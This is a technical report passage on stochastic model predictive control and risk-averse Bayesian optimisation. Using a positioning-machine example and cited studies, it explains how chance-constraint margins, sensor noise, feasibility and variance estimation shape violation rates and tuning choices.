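Dynamic programming computes an action for every possible state, which takes too much computation when the state has more than a few components. Model predictive control (MPC) plans only from the current state, over a limited number of future steps, and plans again at the next step. Sorourifar, Makrygirgos and colleagues (2020), in *A Data-Driven Automatic Tuning Method for MPC under Uncertainty*, call it one of the most widely used ways to control systems with several variables and limits.

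### Predict, optimise, apply, repeat

Return to the part that sits x µm from its target. The controller applies a correction u, a disturbance w follows, and the new offset is

x⁺ = x + u + w

For simplicity, let w be normal with mean zero and variance 1 µm². A clamp stands on one side of the target, so the offset toward it must stay within a limit L on at least 95% of steps.

The controller begins by predicting the next few offsets for a planned series of corrections. Each correction shifts the mean, and each independent disturbance adds 1 to the variance. The normal equivalent of the chance constraint then requires, for every predicted step,

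mean + 1.645 × standard deviation ≤ L

Engineers call this constraint tightening, because the mean has to respect a stricter limit than the real one. The controller finds the plan with the lowest expected cost among those that meet the stricter limit. It applies only the first correction, then measures the new offset and makes a new plan. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg (2026) explain in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* that this repetition is a form of feedback, since each new plan starts from the latest measured offset.

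Corrections fixed in advance make the predictions too pessimistic, because the real controller will respond to later disturbances. Most methods therefore build a response into the prediction. In a system with several state variables, x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, the planned correction is u = Kx + c, where K is a fixed feedback gain and c is the part that the controller optimises. If W is the covariance matrix of the disturbance, the mean m and the covariance matrix Σ of the state follow

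m⁺ = (A + BK)m + Bc

Σ⁺ = (A + BK)Σ(A + BK)ᵀ + W

and a limit hᵀx ≤ L becomes

hᵀm + z(1 − ε) × √(hᵀΣh) ≤ L

The second equation does not contain c, so the engineer can calculate all the margins before the system starts. In the example, A and B are 1, so a gain of −0.5 removes half of the deviation at each step, and the variance goes from s² to s²/4 + 1.

| Steps ahead | Variance, corrections fixed in advance | 5% margin | Variance, half of each deviation corrected | 5% margin |
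|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.64 µm | 1.00 | 1.64 µm |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.33 µm | 1.25 | 1.84 µm |
| 3 | 3.00 | 2.85 µm | 1.31 | 1.88 µm |
| 10 | 10.00 | 5.20 µm | 1.33 | 1.90 µm |

### Sensor noise inside the loop

These figures are for a controller that receives the exact offset x. If it instead receives a reading y = x + v, the measurement error v, with a variance of 2 µm², also affects the part's position. When an operator only records the peak error of finished moves, measurement error makes the record less accurate but doesn't affect the parts. Here the controller acts on the reading, so some of the measurement error moves the part.

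The controller can estimate the offset with a Kalman filter, the standard filter for a linear system with normal noise, which moves its prediction part of the way towards each reading. Let P be the variance of the prediction's error. The filter gives the reading a weight of P/(P + 2), which leaves an error variance of 2P/(P + 2). The next disturbance adds 1, so in the long run

P = 2P/(P + 2) + 1

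The solution is P = 2. The filter therefore moves halfway towards each reading, and its estimate has an error variance of 1.

If the controller sets u to minus the estimated offset, the true offset has a variance of 2, with 1 from the estimation error and 1 from the new disturbance. With a perfect sensor, the true offset would have a variance of 1. The readings have a variance of 4 because measurement error adds another 2.

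| Variance used for the margin | 5% margin | Steps that really break the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1, the process noise w alone (ignores the sensor) | 1.64 µm | 12.2% |
| 2, the true offset | 2.33 µm | 5.0% |
| 4, the readings at face value | 3.29 µm | 1.0% |

An engineer who measures w on a test bench but ignores sensor error will see violations at more than twice the accepted rate. Subtracting the sensor's variance from the variance of the readings still gives the part's actual variance, 4 − 2 = 2, because the error in a reading has not yet moved the part when the sensor takes that reading. This actual variance includes the variation that earlier sensor errors caused.

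With feedback, a better sensor improves the parts. Halving the sensor's standard deviation lowers the variance of the true offset from 2 to 1.37 and the margin to 1.92 µm. With the original sensor, a controller that cancelled each reading in full would respond too strongly to the sensor's errors and raise the variance to 3, while one that corrected only a quarter of each reading would let disturbances build up and raise it to 2.57.

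Muntwiler, Wabersich and colleagues (2022), in *LQG for Constrained Linear Systems*, do the same calculation for any linear system with normal noise. They track two errors together, the state's deviation e from the plan and the filter's estimation error Δ. The deviation follows

e⁺ = (A + BK)e − BKΔ + w

and its covariance sets the margin. With A and B equal to 1 and K equal to −1, the equation reduces to e⁺ = Δ + w, which has a variance of 2 as before.

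A limit can apply to the state or to the readings, and the difference is easy to overlook. Sorourifar and colleagues model process noise and measurement noise separately, but their chance constraint applies to the measured output. For the part, that choice would give the 3.29 µm margin, and readings that exceed the limit only because of measurement error would count as violations.

### Planned and actual violation rates

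The part can break the limit at a different rate from the one the plan allows, even when the noise model is exact. Suppose again that the sensor is perfect, and that the plan fixes its corrections in advance and holds one position for two steps. The variance two steps ahead is 2, so the plan keeps the mean 2.33 µm from the limit, which allows a 5% chance of breaking it at the second step. But the controller replans after one step and corrects the new offset, so the real variance never goes above 1 and the part breaks the limit on only 1.0% of steps.

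The violation rate also depends on the starting state. If the controller corrects half of each deviation, the variance is 1.33 µm² and a 5% margin is 1.90 µm. The chance of a violation at the next step is then 18% if the part is now 2 µm too close to the clamp and 0.2% if it is 2 µm too far away, while the rate over all states is 5%. A controller that must keep the chance at or below 5% from every state it may reach has to hold the part further from the clamp or correct harder, which brings its overall rate below 5%.

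The usual construction also limits each predicted step separately. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) argues that this guarantees nothing about the entire path the system actually takes. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) addresses this for linear systems by setting the margins offline with conformal prediction, which ranks the errors in recorded data and uses a high-ranked one as the margin, without assuming a distribution. The resulting guarantee covers all the steps of a run jointly, and the method adds no computation while the system is running.

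Sorourifar and colleagues treat the size of the margin as a controller setting and tune it using simulations of the complete loop, instead of relying on predicted violation rates. They count how often whole runs stay within the limits, and an optimiser adjusts the margin. They assume that each simulation takes enough computation to limit them to about 100 evaluations or fewer, so the optimiser has to work with noisy estimates of the violation rate.

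### When no plan is acceptable

A chance constraint tolerates some bad outcomes, and after one of them there may be no plan that satisfies the constraint. Suppose the machine can move the part by at most 2 µm a step, and the controller holds it 1.64 µm inside the limit. On 2.3% of steps, a disturbance pushes the part more than 2 µm towards the clamp, which puts it outside the limit. Even the largest correction would then leave the predicted mean less than 1.64 µm inside the limit, so the solver returns no correction.

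A controller has recursive feasibility if having a valid plan at the first step guarantees one at every later step. The usual proof takes the previous plan, drops its first step and adds a safe step at the end. This shifted plan remains valid without noise, but noise moves the system away from the predicted state, so the proof fails.

*On stochastic MPC formulations with closed-loop guarantees* (Köhler, Geuss and Zeilinger, 2023) sorts the remedies into two families. One family makes the margins large enough to withstand any disturbance. The version the paper analyses, which it calls robust-stochastic, sets the margin by treating the next disturbance as random and every later one as the worst possible. This requires disturbances with a known bound, which rules out normally distributed noise.

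The other family changes the state from which the plan starts. An early version used the measured state if that left the problem solvable and the previously predicted state otherwise. *Stochastic Data-driven Predictive Control of Linear Systems with Sub-Gaussian Disturbances* (2026) uses this fallback for disturbances whose tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve. *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (2018) instead always applies the constraints to the predicted state, which moves exactly as planned. A fixed feedback rule handles deviations from the predicted state, and the margin already covers their spread. The measured state enters only the cost function, so an unlikely disturbance cannot make the problem unsolvable.

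The fixed rule in indirect feedback responds in proportion to the deviation, so a large enough deviation requires a correction above the 2 µm limit. Köhler and colleagues note that methods for unbounded noise typically turn hard limits on the input into chance constraints. A real motor stops at its limit, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to it.

Many practical controllers soften the constraint. They add a slack variable, the amount by which the plan may exceed the limit, and penalize its use. This ensures that a plan always exists, but the penalty does not correspond to any stated violation rate.

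### What the starting state costs

The choice of starting state strongly affects violation rates and costs. Both research groups tested this on a simulated chain of four linked quantities, in which the input acts on the last one and reaches the others gradually. Costs in the table are comparable only within a test.

| Test | Constraints start from | Permitted rate | Observed rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
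| Köhler and colleagues: hold steady | predicted state | 30% | 27.1% | 1.00 |
| | measured state | 30% | 0.00% | 1.20 |
| Köhler and colleagues: stay close to the limit | predicted state | 10% | 9.5% | 0.0171 |
| | measured state | 10% | 0.005% | 0.0006 |
| Muntwiler and colleagues: noisy sensor | predicted state | 16% | 16.1% | 377.7 |
| | estimated state, if a plan exists | 16% | 0.3% | 554,981.6 |

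In the tests by Köhler and colleagues, the robust-stochastic controller is the one that starts from the measured state. A single step's disturbance barely changes the constrained quantity, so nearly all of the margin comes from the worst-case part, and the controller almost never breaks the limit. When the aim is to hold steady, this caution raises the control cost by 20%.

The same controller, which uses the measured state, also performs better when the aim is to stay close to the limit. The cost is then the average distance from the limit, and this controller's is about 30 times smaller. After a harmless disturbance it can move right up to the limit, whereas indirect feedback keeps a margin for all the disturbances that might have accumulated since the start, even if the latest measurement shows that they have cancelled out. A low violation rate therefore does not reliably indicate wasted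 performance. Köhler and colleagues also propose a compromise that resets the predicted state to the measured one at fixed intervals. In the first test, resetting every 35 steps gave a violation rate of 5.75% and a cost of 1.09.

The large gap in the test by Muntwiler and colleagues needs the same caution. They chose the limit so that the best unconstrained controller would just meet it, and indirect feedback reproduces that controller exactly, so this is the most favourable case for indirect feedback. In a second test, which started off target, the unconstrained controller broke the limit on up to 35.3% of runs. Indirect feedback kept the rate at 16.1%, with a control cost about 10% higher. The observed rates are the highest at any time step over 100,000 simulated runs, which is why they can slightly exceed 16%.

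### Carrying a risk limit over to operation

Until recently, guarantees about the violation rate in operation mostly concerned chance constraints. Schießl, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints*, prove that indirect feedback also carries other risk limits, such as limits on CVaR, over to closed-loop operation. The risk measure ρ only has to be monotone, be translation invariant and depend only on the distribution.

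The proof is short. Write the state in operation as X = Z + E, where Z is the planned position and E the deviation. The deviation depends only on the disturbances and the fixed gain, so the engineer can calculate ρ(E) in advance. Every plan keeps Z at or below L − ρ(E), whatever has happened so far. In every case, therefore,

X ≤ L − ρ(E) + E

Monotonicity lets us apply ρ to both sides, and translation invariance takes the constants out:

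ρ(X) ≤ L − ρ(E) + ρ(E) = L

The result is not obvious because the controller reacts to measurements, which makes Z random. The bound on Z holds for every history, so the proof works regardless of how Z is distributed.

The theorem assumes a linear system, independent disturbances with the same distribution, an exactly measured state, a fixed gain that stabilises the system, and a problem that is solvable at the start. It also assumes a terminal set, a region where the plan must end and from which the fixed rule can continue safely. The disturbances need not be normal, but if they are not, ρ(E) is usually hard to calculate exactly. For normal noise, the margin is again a factor times the standard deviation of E. VaR and CVaR have the same factors as for a single decision, and entropic VaR has the Bernstein factor.

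Schießl and colleagues tested the method on a simulated voltage converter with 15,000 runs and a 40% tail. They used the mean, VaR, CVaR and entropic VaR in turn, and the limit held every time. The long-run average cost reached the theoretical optimum with the best gain but settled at a higher value with a poorer one.

Real machines violate the assumption of exact measurement more often than any other. The proof uses that assumption only to determine the distribution of E, which Muntwiler and colleagues calculate for a noisy sensor. The proof therefore seems easy to extend to normal measurement noise, though Schießl and colleagues do not prove this. For the part, whose true variance is 2, a 5% CVaR limit would need a margin of 2.92 µm. The guarantee also holds only on average over all runs from the same start, so it allows a higher risk in a run that is already going badly.

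### Choosing the gain while running

A single gain rarely suits every situation. A vehicle in open space can drift a little, while one beside an obstacle needs tight control. The best division of the total risk among the predicted steps also depends on the situation. Optimising the gain and the risk division together is hard because the gain changes the spread, which is multiplied in each margin by the factor z, set by that step's share of the risk.

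Marques Barbosa and Löfberg prepare a list of gains in advance, and the controller chooses a gain and the risk allocation together at each step. Binary variables, exactly one of which equals 1, represent the choice of gain, so they can rewrite the product of the gain and risk terms in three alternative forms that become convex when the binary requirement is relaxed. Each form replaces a function of the risk with a simpler, conservative approximation. A standard search method can then rule out many gains without solving the full problem for each.

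In one simulation, a vehicle has to stay inside a region and reach a target, with 125 candidate gains, ten predicted steps and a total risk of 15%.

| Average solving time per step | Fastest form | The other two forms | All 125 gains in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 0.31 s | 0.38 s and 0.73 s | 1.40 s |
| One obstacle | 0.35 s | 4.9 s and 9.2 s | 224 s |

The times come from a single simulated trip in each setting. The trip without an obstacle involved five choices of gain and the trip with an obstacle involved six, so the ability to switch gains mattered. In one comparison, the weakest feedback gave the highest cost because it suppressed disturbances poorly and the planned corrections had to be larger. Penalizing risk more heavily made the vehicle take a longer route around the obstacle.

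Two obstacles remain to using the method on a real vehicle. The model advances in steps of 0.1, presumably seconds, and even the fastest form takes longer than three of these steps to compute one correction. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg also state that they did not address recursive feasibility, so an unlikely disturbance could leave the vehicle without a plan.

### Violation rates and energy in heated buildings

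In building heating, the room temperature should stay above a limit while people are present, but some discomfort is acceptable, and allowing it saves energy. Shi, Salzmann and Jones (2024), in *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control*, argue that fixed chance constraints are too cautious here, for the reasons above, and that engineers seldom know the noise distribution. Their controller widens or narrows its margin according to the violations so far, and switches to the building's ordinary controller if violations become too frequent.

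The simulations covered three buildings during the two coldest weeks, when heating demand peaks, with noisy temperature readings and a decision every 15 minutes. The table gives averages over five runs. Severity is the number of degrees below the limit multiplied by the hours spent there, in kelvin-hours (Kh).

| Building | Permitted rate | Observed rate | Energy, compared with the ordinary controller | Severity |
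|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 1.25% | 1.10% | 71.0% | 0.00 Kh |
| | 5% | 4.46% | 69.9% | 0.03 Kh |
| | 20% | 17.43% | 68.2% | 1.90 Kh |
| School | 1.25% | 1.07% | 91.1% | 0.25 Kh |
| | 5% | 4.24% | 88.8% | 0.88 Kh |
| | 20% | 14.96% | 86.1% | 3.68 Kh |
| Office | 1.25% | 1.19% | 77.0% | 0.15 Kh |
| | 5% | 4.82% | 72.9% | 0.65 Kh |
| | 20% | 17.75% | 70.4% | 3.44 Kh |

Most of the saving comes from planning ahead, not from tolerating discomfort. The house saves 29% at a permitted violation rate of 1.25%, and raising that rate to 20% adds less than three percentage points to the saving. With no margin, the controller broke the limit on 18% to 21% of steps in the three buildings. Keeping violations to 5% of steps used only 2.8% to 3.7% more energy.

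Shi and colleagues also ran the controller in an occupied lecture hall on a Swiss campus. At a permitted violation rate of 5%, it used 20.5% less energy than the ordinary controller. Compared with a looser setting, it used 5.0% more energy and had 39.8% fewer violations. They counted violations from the average of four wall sensors, so near the limit a sensor error can produce a false violation or hide a real one.

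A violation rate is a poor measure of discomfort. At the 5% setting, the observed rates in the three simulated buildings were nearly equal, but the severity in the school was about 30 times that in the house. In *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, Shi and Jones (2026) therefore let the user set a budget for severity, measured in Kelvin-hours (Kh). A budget of 0.005 Kh per 15-minute step corresponds to an average shortfall or excess of 0.02 degrees. In a simulated single-zone building, that budget cut energy use by 31.9% and severity by 36.2% compared with the ordinary controller.

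They then installed the controller in an occupied home with a commercial heat pump and ran three six-day tests. Average severity stayed close to the budget or below it. The method retains the soft constraints that guarantee a plan at every step, and it does not require a linear system or independent disturbances. However, the evidence that it keeps to the budget is empirical, and six days is a short time to encounter unusual weather.

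## Learning the noise while optimising

The controllers in the previous section need a noise model in advance. An engineer with a new machine often knows neither the average result of a setting nor its spread, and every trial takes time on the machine. Bayesian optimisation is a way to find a good setting in few trials. Its usual form optimises only the average, but some newer versions also estimate the spread from repeated trials and penalise it. The spread across repeated trials includes measurement error as well as process noise.

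### Predicting settings that nobody has tried

In Bayesian optimisation, the operator tries a few settings and fits a statistical model to the results, then repeatedly uses the model to pick the next setting, tries it and updates the model. Stenger and colleagues trace the idea to work by Kushner in 1964 and its first use on robot hardware to 2007, when Lizotte and colleagues tuned a robot's gait. Stenger and colleagues recommend the method when trials are expensive and noisy. They tested it by tuning four controller gains on a simulated cart and pole over 40 trials. The best version reached a median cost of 4,310, compared with 4,647 for trials spread evenly over the range.

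The model is usually a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown average result at each setting as a normally distributed quantity. A function called the kernel, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the averages at two settings. It falls as the settings move apart, so a result at one setting is also evidence about its neighbours. Suppose the operator expects an average of m everywhere and then observes y at setting x₁, with noise of variance v. The prediction for any setting x is normal, with

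mean = m + k(x, x₁) / (k(x₁, x₁) + v) × (y − m)

variance = k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / (k(x₁, x₁) + v)

Suppose the operator of the positioning machine fixes the speed and tunes a controller gain to reduce the peak error, which is now the performance metric. Before any trial, the operator expects an average peak error of 8 µm at every gain, with a standard deviation of 1 µm. Ten moves at one gain give readings that average 7.0 µm. Single readings have a variance of 2.25 µm², so v is 2.25/10 = 0.225 µm².

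| Gain | Covariance with the tried gain | Predicted average | Standard deviation of the prediction | Average minus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already tried | 1 | 7.18 µm | 0.43 µm | 6.33 µm |
| Nearby | 0.6 | 7.51 µm | 0.84 µm | 5.83 µm |
| Far away | 0 | 8.00 µm | 1.00 µm | 6.00 µm |

A common rule is to try the setting with the lowest value in the last column, the lower confidence bound. Here that setting is the nearby gain. The rule favours settings that look good and settings the operator knows little about, so it balances using what the trials have shown against learning more.

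The standard deviation in the table is epistemic, and more trials would shrink it towards zero. It does not include the spread from move to move, which affects the calculation only through v. An operator who follows this rule therefore treats a steady gain and an erratic one as equally good if they have the same average.

### A second model for the variance

Makarova, Usmanova and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-averse Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization*, replace the average with a mean-variance score. For a cost, the score to minimise is

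f(x) + α × ρ²(x)

where f(x) is the average result at setting x, ρ²(x) is the variance of the results and α is the weight on variance. Both functions are unknown at the start. Their algorithm, RAHBO, learns them together.

In each round the operator runs one setting k times and calculates the sample mean and the sample variance. The sample mean goes into a Gaussian process that models f, and the sample variance goes into a second Gaussian process that models ρ². The next setting is the one that minimises

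lower bound on f(x) + α × lower bound on ρ²(x)

A few runs can scatter widely by chance, so without the lower bound on the variance, the search might never return to a setting that had an unlucky first round.

A sample variance is imprecise. For normal noise, its standard error is √(2/(k − 1)) times the true variance, which is 47% at k = 10 and 141% at k = 2. The second model can reduce this error by combining evidence from neighbouring settings, but only if the variance changes smoothly across settings. The first model also needs the variance, to weight each sample mean. RAHBO gives it the upper bound on ρ² divided by k, so the predictions of f are conservative.

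At the end, the operator switches to upper bounds on both f and ρ² and picks the tried setting with the lowest pessimistic score. This prevents the operator from choosing a setting only because there is little data about it.

Makarova and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the average gap between the scores of the tried settings and the best possible score shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. The proof assumes smooth f and ρ², noise with tails no heavier than a bell curve's, and a known upper limit on the variance.

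On a standard test function with three equally good optima that differ only in their noise, the ordinary method sampled the noisiest optimum most often, while RAHBO favoured a quieter one. Another test involved tuning four parameters of the Swiss free-electron laser, which produces very short X-ray pulses, in a simulation built from real measurements. RAHBO substantially reduced the variance of the pulse energy but also slightly lowered its average.

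### How many times to repeat a setting

Repeating every setting a fixed k times wastes trials on settings that are clearly poor. *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL* (Che, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of repeats vary between 2 and 20. After each run, the algorithm compares the optimistic score of the current setting with the pessimistic score of the best setting so far, and stops repeating the current setting if its optimistic score is no better.

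Suppose the best gain so far has a pessimistic score of 10.2 µm. After two moves, a new gain has an optimistic score of 9.1 µm, so it may still be better, and the operator continues. If the optimistic score has risen to 10.4 µm after six moves, the operator abandons the gain and saves up to 14 moves.

Che and colleagues applied the method to reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and reward. Two training runs with identical settings can end very differently. They trained each of 512 settings 50 times on each of 19 tasks, and the competing methods then drew on these stored results. The table gives each method's average rank on the mean-variance score (1 is best) and the average number of training runs it needed to reduce the shortfall to a given fraction of its initial value.

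| Method | Average rank | Runs to reach 50% | Runs to reach 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, 2 to 20 repeats | 1.79 | 108 | 194 |
| RAHBO, 20 repeats | 2.42 | 133 | 305 |
| RAHBO, 2 repeats | 2.37 | 139 | 148 |
| Average only, 20 repeats | 3.42 | 198 | 359 |

The run counts cover only the 12 and 11 tasks on which every method reached the target. The adaptive method beat both versions of RAHBO on 7 of the 19 tasks and at least one of them on 16. Its main benefit is that nobody has to guess k, since the best fixed value differed between groups of tasks. It did worst where good settings were rare, because without a good benchmark the rule keeps repeating poor settings.

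Che and colleagues prove that varying the number of repeats does no harm in the long run, but their proof does not cover a stopping rule that depends on the results. They also point out that penalising variance does not directly target rare failures.

### Keeping every trial within the limit

An engineer tuning a real machine may have to avoid bad trials. König and colleagues combined RAHBO with a safe search method called GoOSE to make RAGoOSE. It uses three Gaussian processes, one each for the performance metric's average, the performance metric's variance and the constraint metric.

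The safe set contains every setting at which the constraint model's prediction plus three standard deviations is within the limit. The operator must know at least one safe setting at the start. To find settings outside the safe set that might also be safe, the algorithm takes the lower bound on the constraint metric at the edge of the set and adds the estimated slope times the distance, plus a small allowance. With a limit of 10 µm, a lower bound of 8.2 µm at the edge, a slope of 0.5 µm per unit of gain and an allowance of 0.2 µm, the result for a gain three units away is 9.9 µm, so that gain might be safe.

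If the most promising setting is in the safe set, the operator tries it. If that setting is only possibly safe, the operator tries the nearest setting on the edge of the safe set that could help show whether it is safe. The safe set therefore expands only towards promising settings. The operator finally chooses the setting in the safe set with the lowest pessimistic score, as in RAHBO.

König and colleagues first tested this on an artificial cost curve with three equally low minima. One breaks the constraint, one is safe but noisy, and one is safe and steady. They ran the search 30 times, each with 200 rounds of ten evaluations, and compared their method with GoOSE and with a constrained method that may break the constraint while searching.

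| | RAGoOSE | GoOSE | Constrained search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the final setting | −0.999 | −0.987 | −0.999 |
| Noise variance at the final setting | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| Constraint violations | 0.03% | 0.07% | 7.90% |
| Computing time | 68.6 s | 28.4 s | 21.4 s |

The reduction in variance and the gap in violations between the safe methods and the constrained search are clear, but the difference in violations between the two safe methods is not. If the percentages refer to the 6,000 rounds, one safe method had about two violations and the other about four. König and colleagues also counted a violation whenever the observed value passed the limit, so noise in the constraint reading alone could cause a violation.

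They then varied α. The paper lists 0, 10 and 30 as the values tried but reports 50 as the best. It scores every search by f + 50ρ², which is exactly what a search with α = 50 minimises. The sweep therefore cannot show which weight an engineer should choose, but it does show that a larger weight leads the algorithm to quieter settings and that α = 0 fails to find the quiet minimum.

The hardware test tuned four gains of the positioning axis in 100 rounds of ten moves, once with α = 0 and once with α = 100. The performance metric was the average position error while the axis settled after a move.

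| | α = 0 | α = 100 | Built-in tuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tracking error | 2.459 nm | 2.543 nm | 4.987 nm |
| Variance between repeats | 0.0092 nm² | 0.0083 nm² | 0.0058 nm² |
| Average plus 100 times the variance | 3.38 nm | 3.38 nm | 5.57 nm |

Both searches halved the tracking error without violating a constraint, but the built-in tuner gave the steadiest result. The tuner would score best only with an α above about 970. The two searches have the same score at α = 100, so the risk-averse search gained nothing by its own criterion. König and colleagues explain that the best-performing settings on this axis also have little noise.

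They credit the noise model for the improvement over the built-in tuner, but the test does not isolate the model's effect. The built-in tuner left one of the four gains, the acceleration feedforward, at zero, whereas both searches set it to about 0.8. Tuning this extra gain may account for much of the improvement.

Learning the variance was also slow. Each round took 32 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for an earlier method without repeats, so 100 rounds took 53 minutes instead of less than three.

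### What repeated trials measure

Makarova, Che, König and their colleagues all use a single noise term. If the operator runs a setting ten times and measures each run once, the sample variance includes both the process variance and the gauge's error variance, and α penalises both.

If the gauge's error variance is the same at every setting, including it in the variance estimate does not change which setting scores best. On the positioning machine, it adds α × 0.81 to every score. But it makes the search less precise, because the variance estimate from ten moves has a standard error of 1.06 µm² instead of 0.68 µm² with a perfect gauge.

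The ranking can change when the error variance depends on the setting. Suppose a high gain makes the machine follow its path more closely but shakes the frame on which the gauge stands. With α = 1 per µm, the scores are as follows.

| | Low gain | High gain |
|---|---|---|
| Average peak error | 8.0 µm | 7.6 µm |
| Process variance | 1.44 µm² | 1.00 µm² |
| Error variance of the gauge | 0.25 µm² | 1.44 µm² |
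| Score from single readings | 9.69 µm | 10.04 µm |
| Score from true outcomes | 9.44 µm | 8.60 µm |

The high gain is better on average and varies less, yet an operator who relies on single readings chooses the low gain. More rounds would only make the wrong choice more certain. A larger α makes the mistake worse because it also increases the weight on the gauge's error.

The published tests contain the same ambiguity. For the laser simulation, Makarova and colleagues estimated the noise from the squared differences between a fitted model and the pulse energy measured by a gas detector, so any detector error counts as variation in the laser. König and colleagues also ran RAGoOSE on a simulated axis, where they added random noise to the calculated tracking error and not to the motion. In this report's terms, that noise is measurement error, though it stands in for real variation. On the real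 axis, they report one variance for the motion and its position sensors together.

### Re-reading each trial

The nested design described earlier solves this problem without adding moves to the search. The operator makes ten moves at a setting, reads each scribed line twice, and subtracts the gauge-error variance left after averaging the two readings from the variance of the run averages. At the high gain, this gives 1.72 − 1.44/2 = 1.00 µm². The operator puts this figure into the second Gaussian process instead of the raw sample variance, and the high gain then scores best.

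The correction is noisy, with a standard error of 0.87 µm² at the high gain. The uncorrected variance would have a standard error of 1.15 µm² and be 1.44 µm² too high. The operator should pass negative estimates on unchanged, because the second model averages over noisy inputs and replacing negative values with zero would raise its predictions.

Gauge error makes the sample mean less certain, so the model for the average should use the full noise variance of the mean, (1.00 + 0.72)/10 = 0.172 µm². RAHBO uses the same variance in this model and in the penalty, but only the penalty should leave out gauge error.

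In some applications the extra readings already exist. Che and colleagues scored each trained program by its average result over 128 test episodes. The variance between episodes, divided by 128, estimates how much of the variance between training runs comes from the limited test. If a move leaves nothing to measure again, the operator needs a second instrument or a calibration. In the example above, one calibration with the machine at rest would not be enough, because the gauge's error depends on the gain.

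### Limits on a noisy metric

König and colleagues let the noise in the performance metric depend on the setting but treated the noise in the constraint metric as constant. They left setting-dependent constraint noise to future work. A more basic limitation is that the safe set bounds the average of the constraint metric, not the result of a single run.

The same is true of a popular approach that Stenger and colleagues trace to two 2014 papers, one by Gardner and colleagues and one by Gelbart and colleagues. The algorithm multiplies a setting's expected improvement over the best so far by the probability that the setting meets the constraint. That probability comes from a model of the average, and it approaches 100% for any setting whose average is within the limit.

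In the example with three speeds and a 10 µm limit, the fast setting has an average peak error of 9.0 µm and exceeds the limit on 20.2% of moves. If the operator accepts a setting once its average plus two standard errors is within the limit, the fast setting typically passes after six moves with a perfect gauge.

Stenger and colleagues instead define the constrained problem with a chance constraint, which limits a quantile of the result. To enforce it, the operator needs upper bounds on both the average and the standard deviation. With bounds two standard errors above each estimate and a 5% risk level, the fast setting fails. The slow setting, which breaks the limit on only 0.6% of moves, passes after about 26 moves, but it would pass a test of its average after one. Checking a quantile takes far more data, which may be why so many methods constrain only the average.

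Conformal control of the violation rate avoids modelling the noise. The operator starts with some margin and changes it after every run. With a 5% risk level and a step of 0.5 µm, a violation widens the margin by 0.475 µm and a run within the limit narrows it by 0.025 µm. After T runs with V violations, the margin has changed by 0.5 × (V − 0.05T), so

violation rate = 5% + change in margin / (0.5 × T)

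If the margin never moves by more than 4 µm, the violation rate is within 0.8 percentage points of 5% after 1,000 runs, whatever the noise. After 40 runs, it can be off by 20 points. The method therefore suits a machine in production better than a short tuning session. It also gives no guarantee about the violation rate at any one setting. Shi and colleagues' heating controller adjusts its margin on a similar principle.

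| What the method controls | Verdict on the fast setting | Effect of random gauge error |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the average is within the limit | passes after about 6 moves | passes after about 9 moves |
| Quantile of the outcome | fails | margin of 2.47 µm instead of 1.97 µm |
| Violation rate over time | margin widens until the operator slows down | real violations fall to about 2% instead of 5% |

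The last two methods need a correction for gauge error, because without it they keep the gauge readings, rather than the actual peak errors, within the limit. A test of the average needs no such correction if the gauge has no offset.

### Noise with heavy tails

Most safe search methods also assume that the noise has the same size everywhere and tails no heavier than a bell curve's. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) requires only that the noise can be sampled by computer. In each round, the algorithm draws samples of the noise and uses the largest as a bound, as in the scenario approach. With the paper's parameters and a single metric, it needs 71 samples in the first round and 171 in the 200th. These samples require no trials because they come from a noise model, but someone must supply that model.

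In a simulated test, the noise grew with the setting and had heavier tails than a normal distribution. The new method stayed within the safety limit, while the standard one broke it. The standard method assumed a noise level of 0.00001, far below the real noise over most of the range, so its failure is weak evidence of how it would perform with a reasonable estimate. In a second test, the new method tuned a simulated robot arm for 200 rounds with no violations, but the noise was constant and normally distributed.

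In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) kept this treatment of noise and replaced the usual smoothness assumptions with sampled functions. They tuned a real pendulum mounted on a rotating arm without a safety violation.

In both papers, a setting is safe if the noise-free constraint function is within its limit. This is the right target if all the noise is measurement error, as with the radar and laser sensors that the 2025 paper gives as examples, because this function is then the actual outcome. If the noise is real variation between runs, the function is only an average, and the guarantee does not cover the next run.

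### How often engineers use these methods

Few hardware studies go this far. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 papers that tuned controllers or robots directly on hardware. Of these studies, 57 used the basic form of Bayesian optimisation, 16 used safe exploration and 10 handled unknown constraints without requiring every trial to be safe. The review's list of extensions has no category for risk-averse methods, although at least three of the studies modelled noise that depends on the setting.

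Stenger and colleagues recommend starting with a model that assumes constant, normally distributed noise, because more flexible models have more parameters and tend to need more data. That is reasonable when the goal is a good average from 40 trials, but it is a poor default for a machine that has to run close to a limit, where the spread determines which settings are acceptable.

They also suggest repeating the initial setting before tuning, to find a sensible range for the noise. Repeating a second, distant setting as well would be a quick check on whether the variance depends on the setting. With ten runs at each setting and normal noise of equal variance, the larger sample variance is more than about four times the smaller only one time in twenty. A ratio above four is therefore good evidence that the noise differs, but ten runs would often miss a twofold difference in variance.

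## Choosing and adjusting the risk level

The methods described so far all require a risk parameter. Choosing its value is easier when decision-makers can see what they would give up at each level.

### The trade-off curve

A trade-off curve gives the best performance available at each risk level. For the positioning machine, the normal equivalent of the chance constraint gives the highest allowed mean error at each level, and the operator finds the fastest cycle with that mean error.

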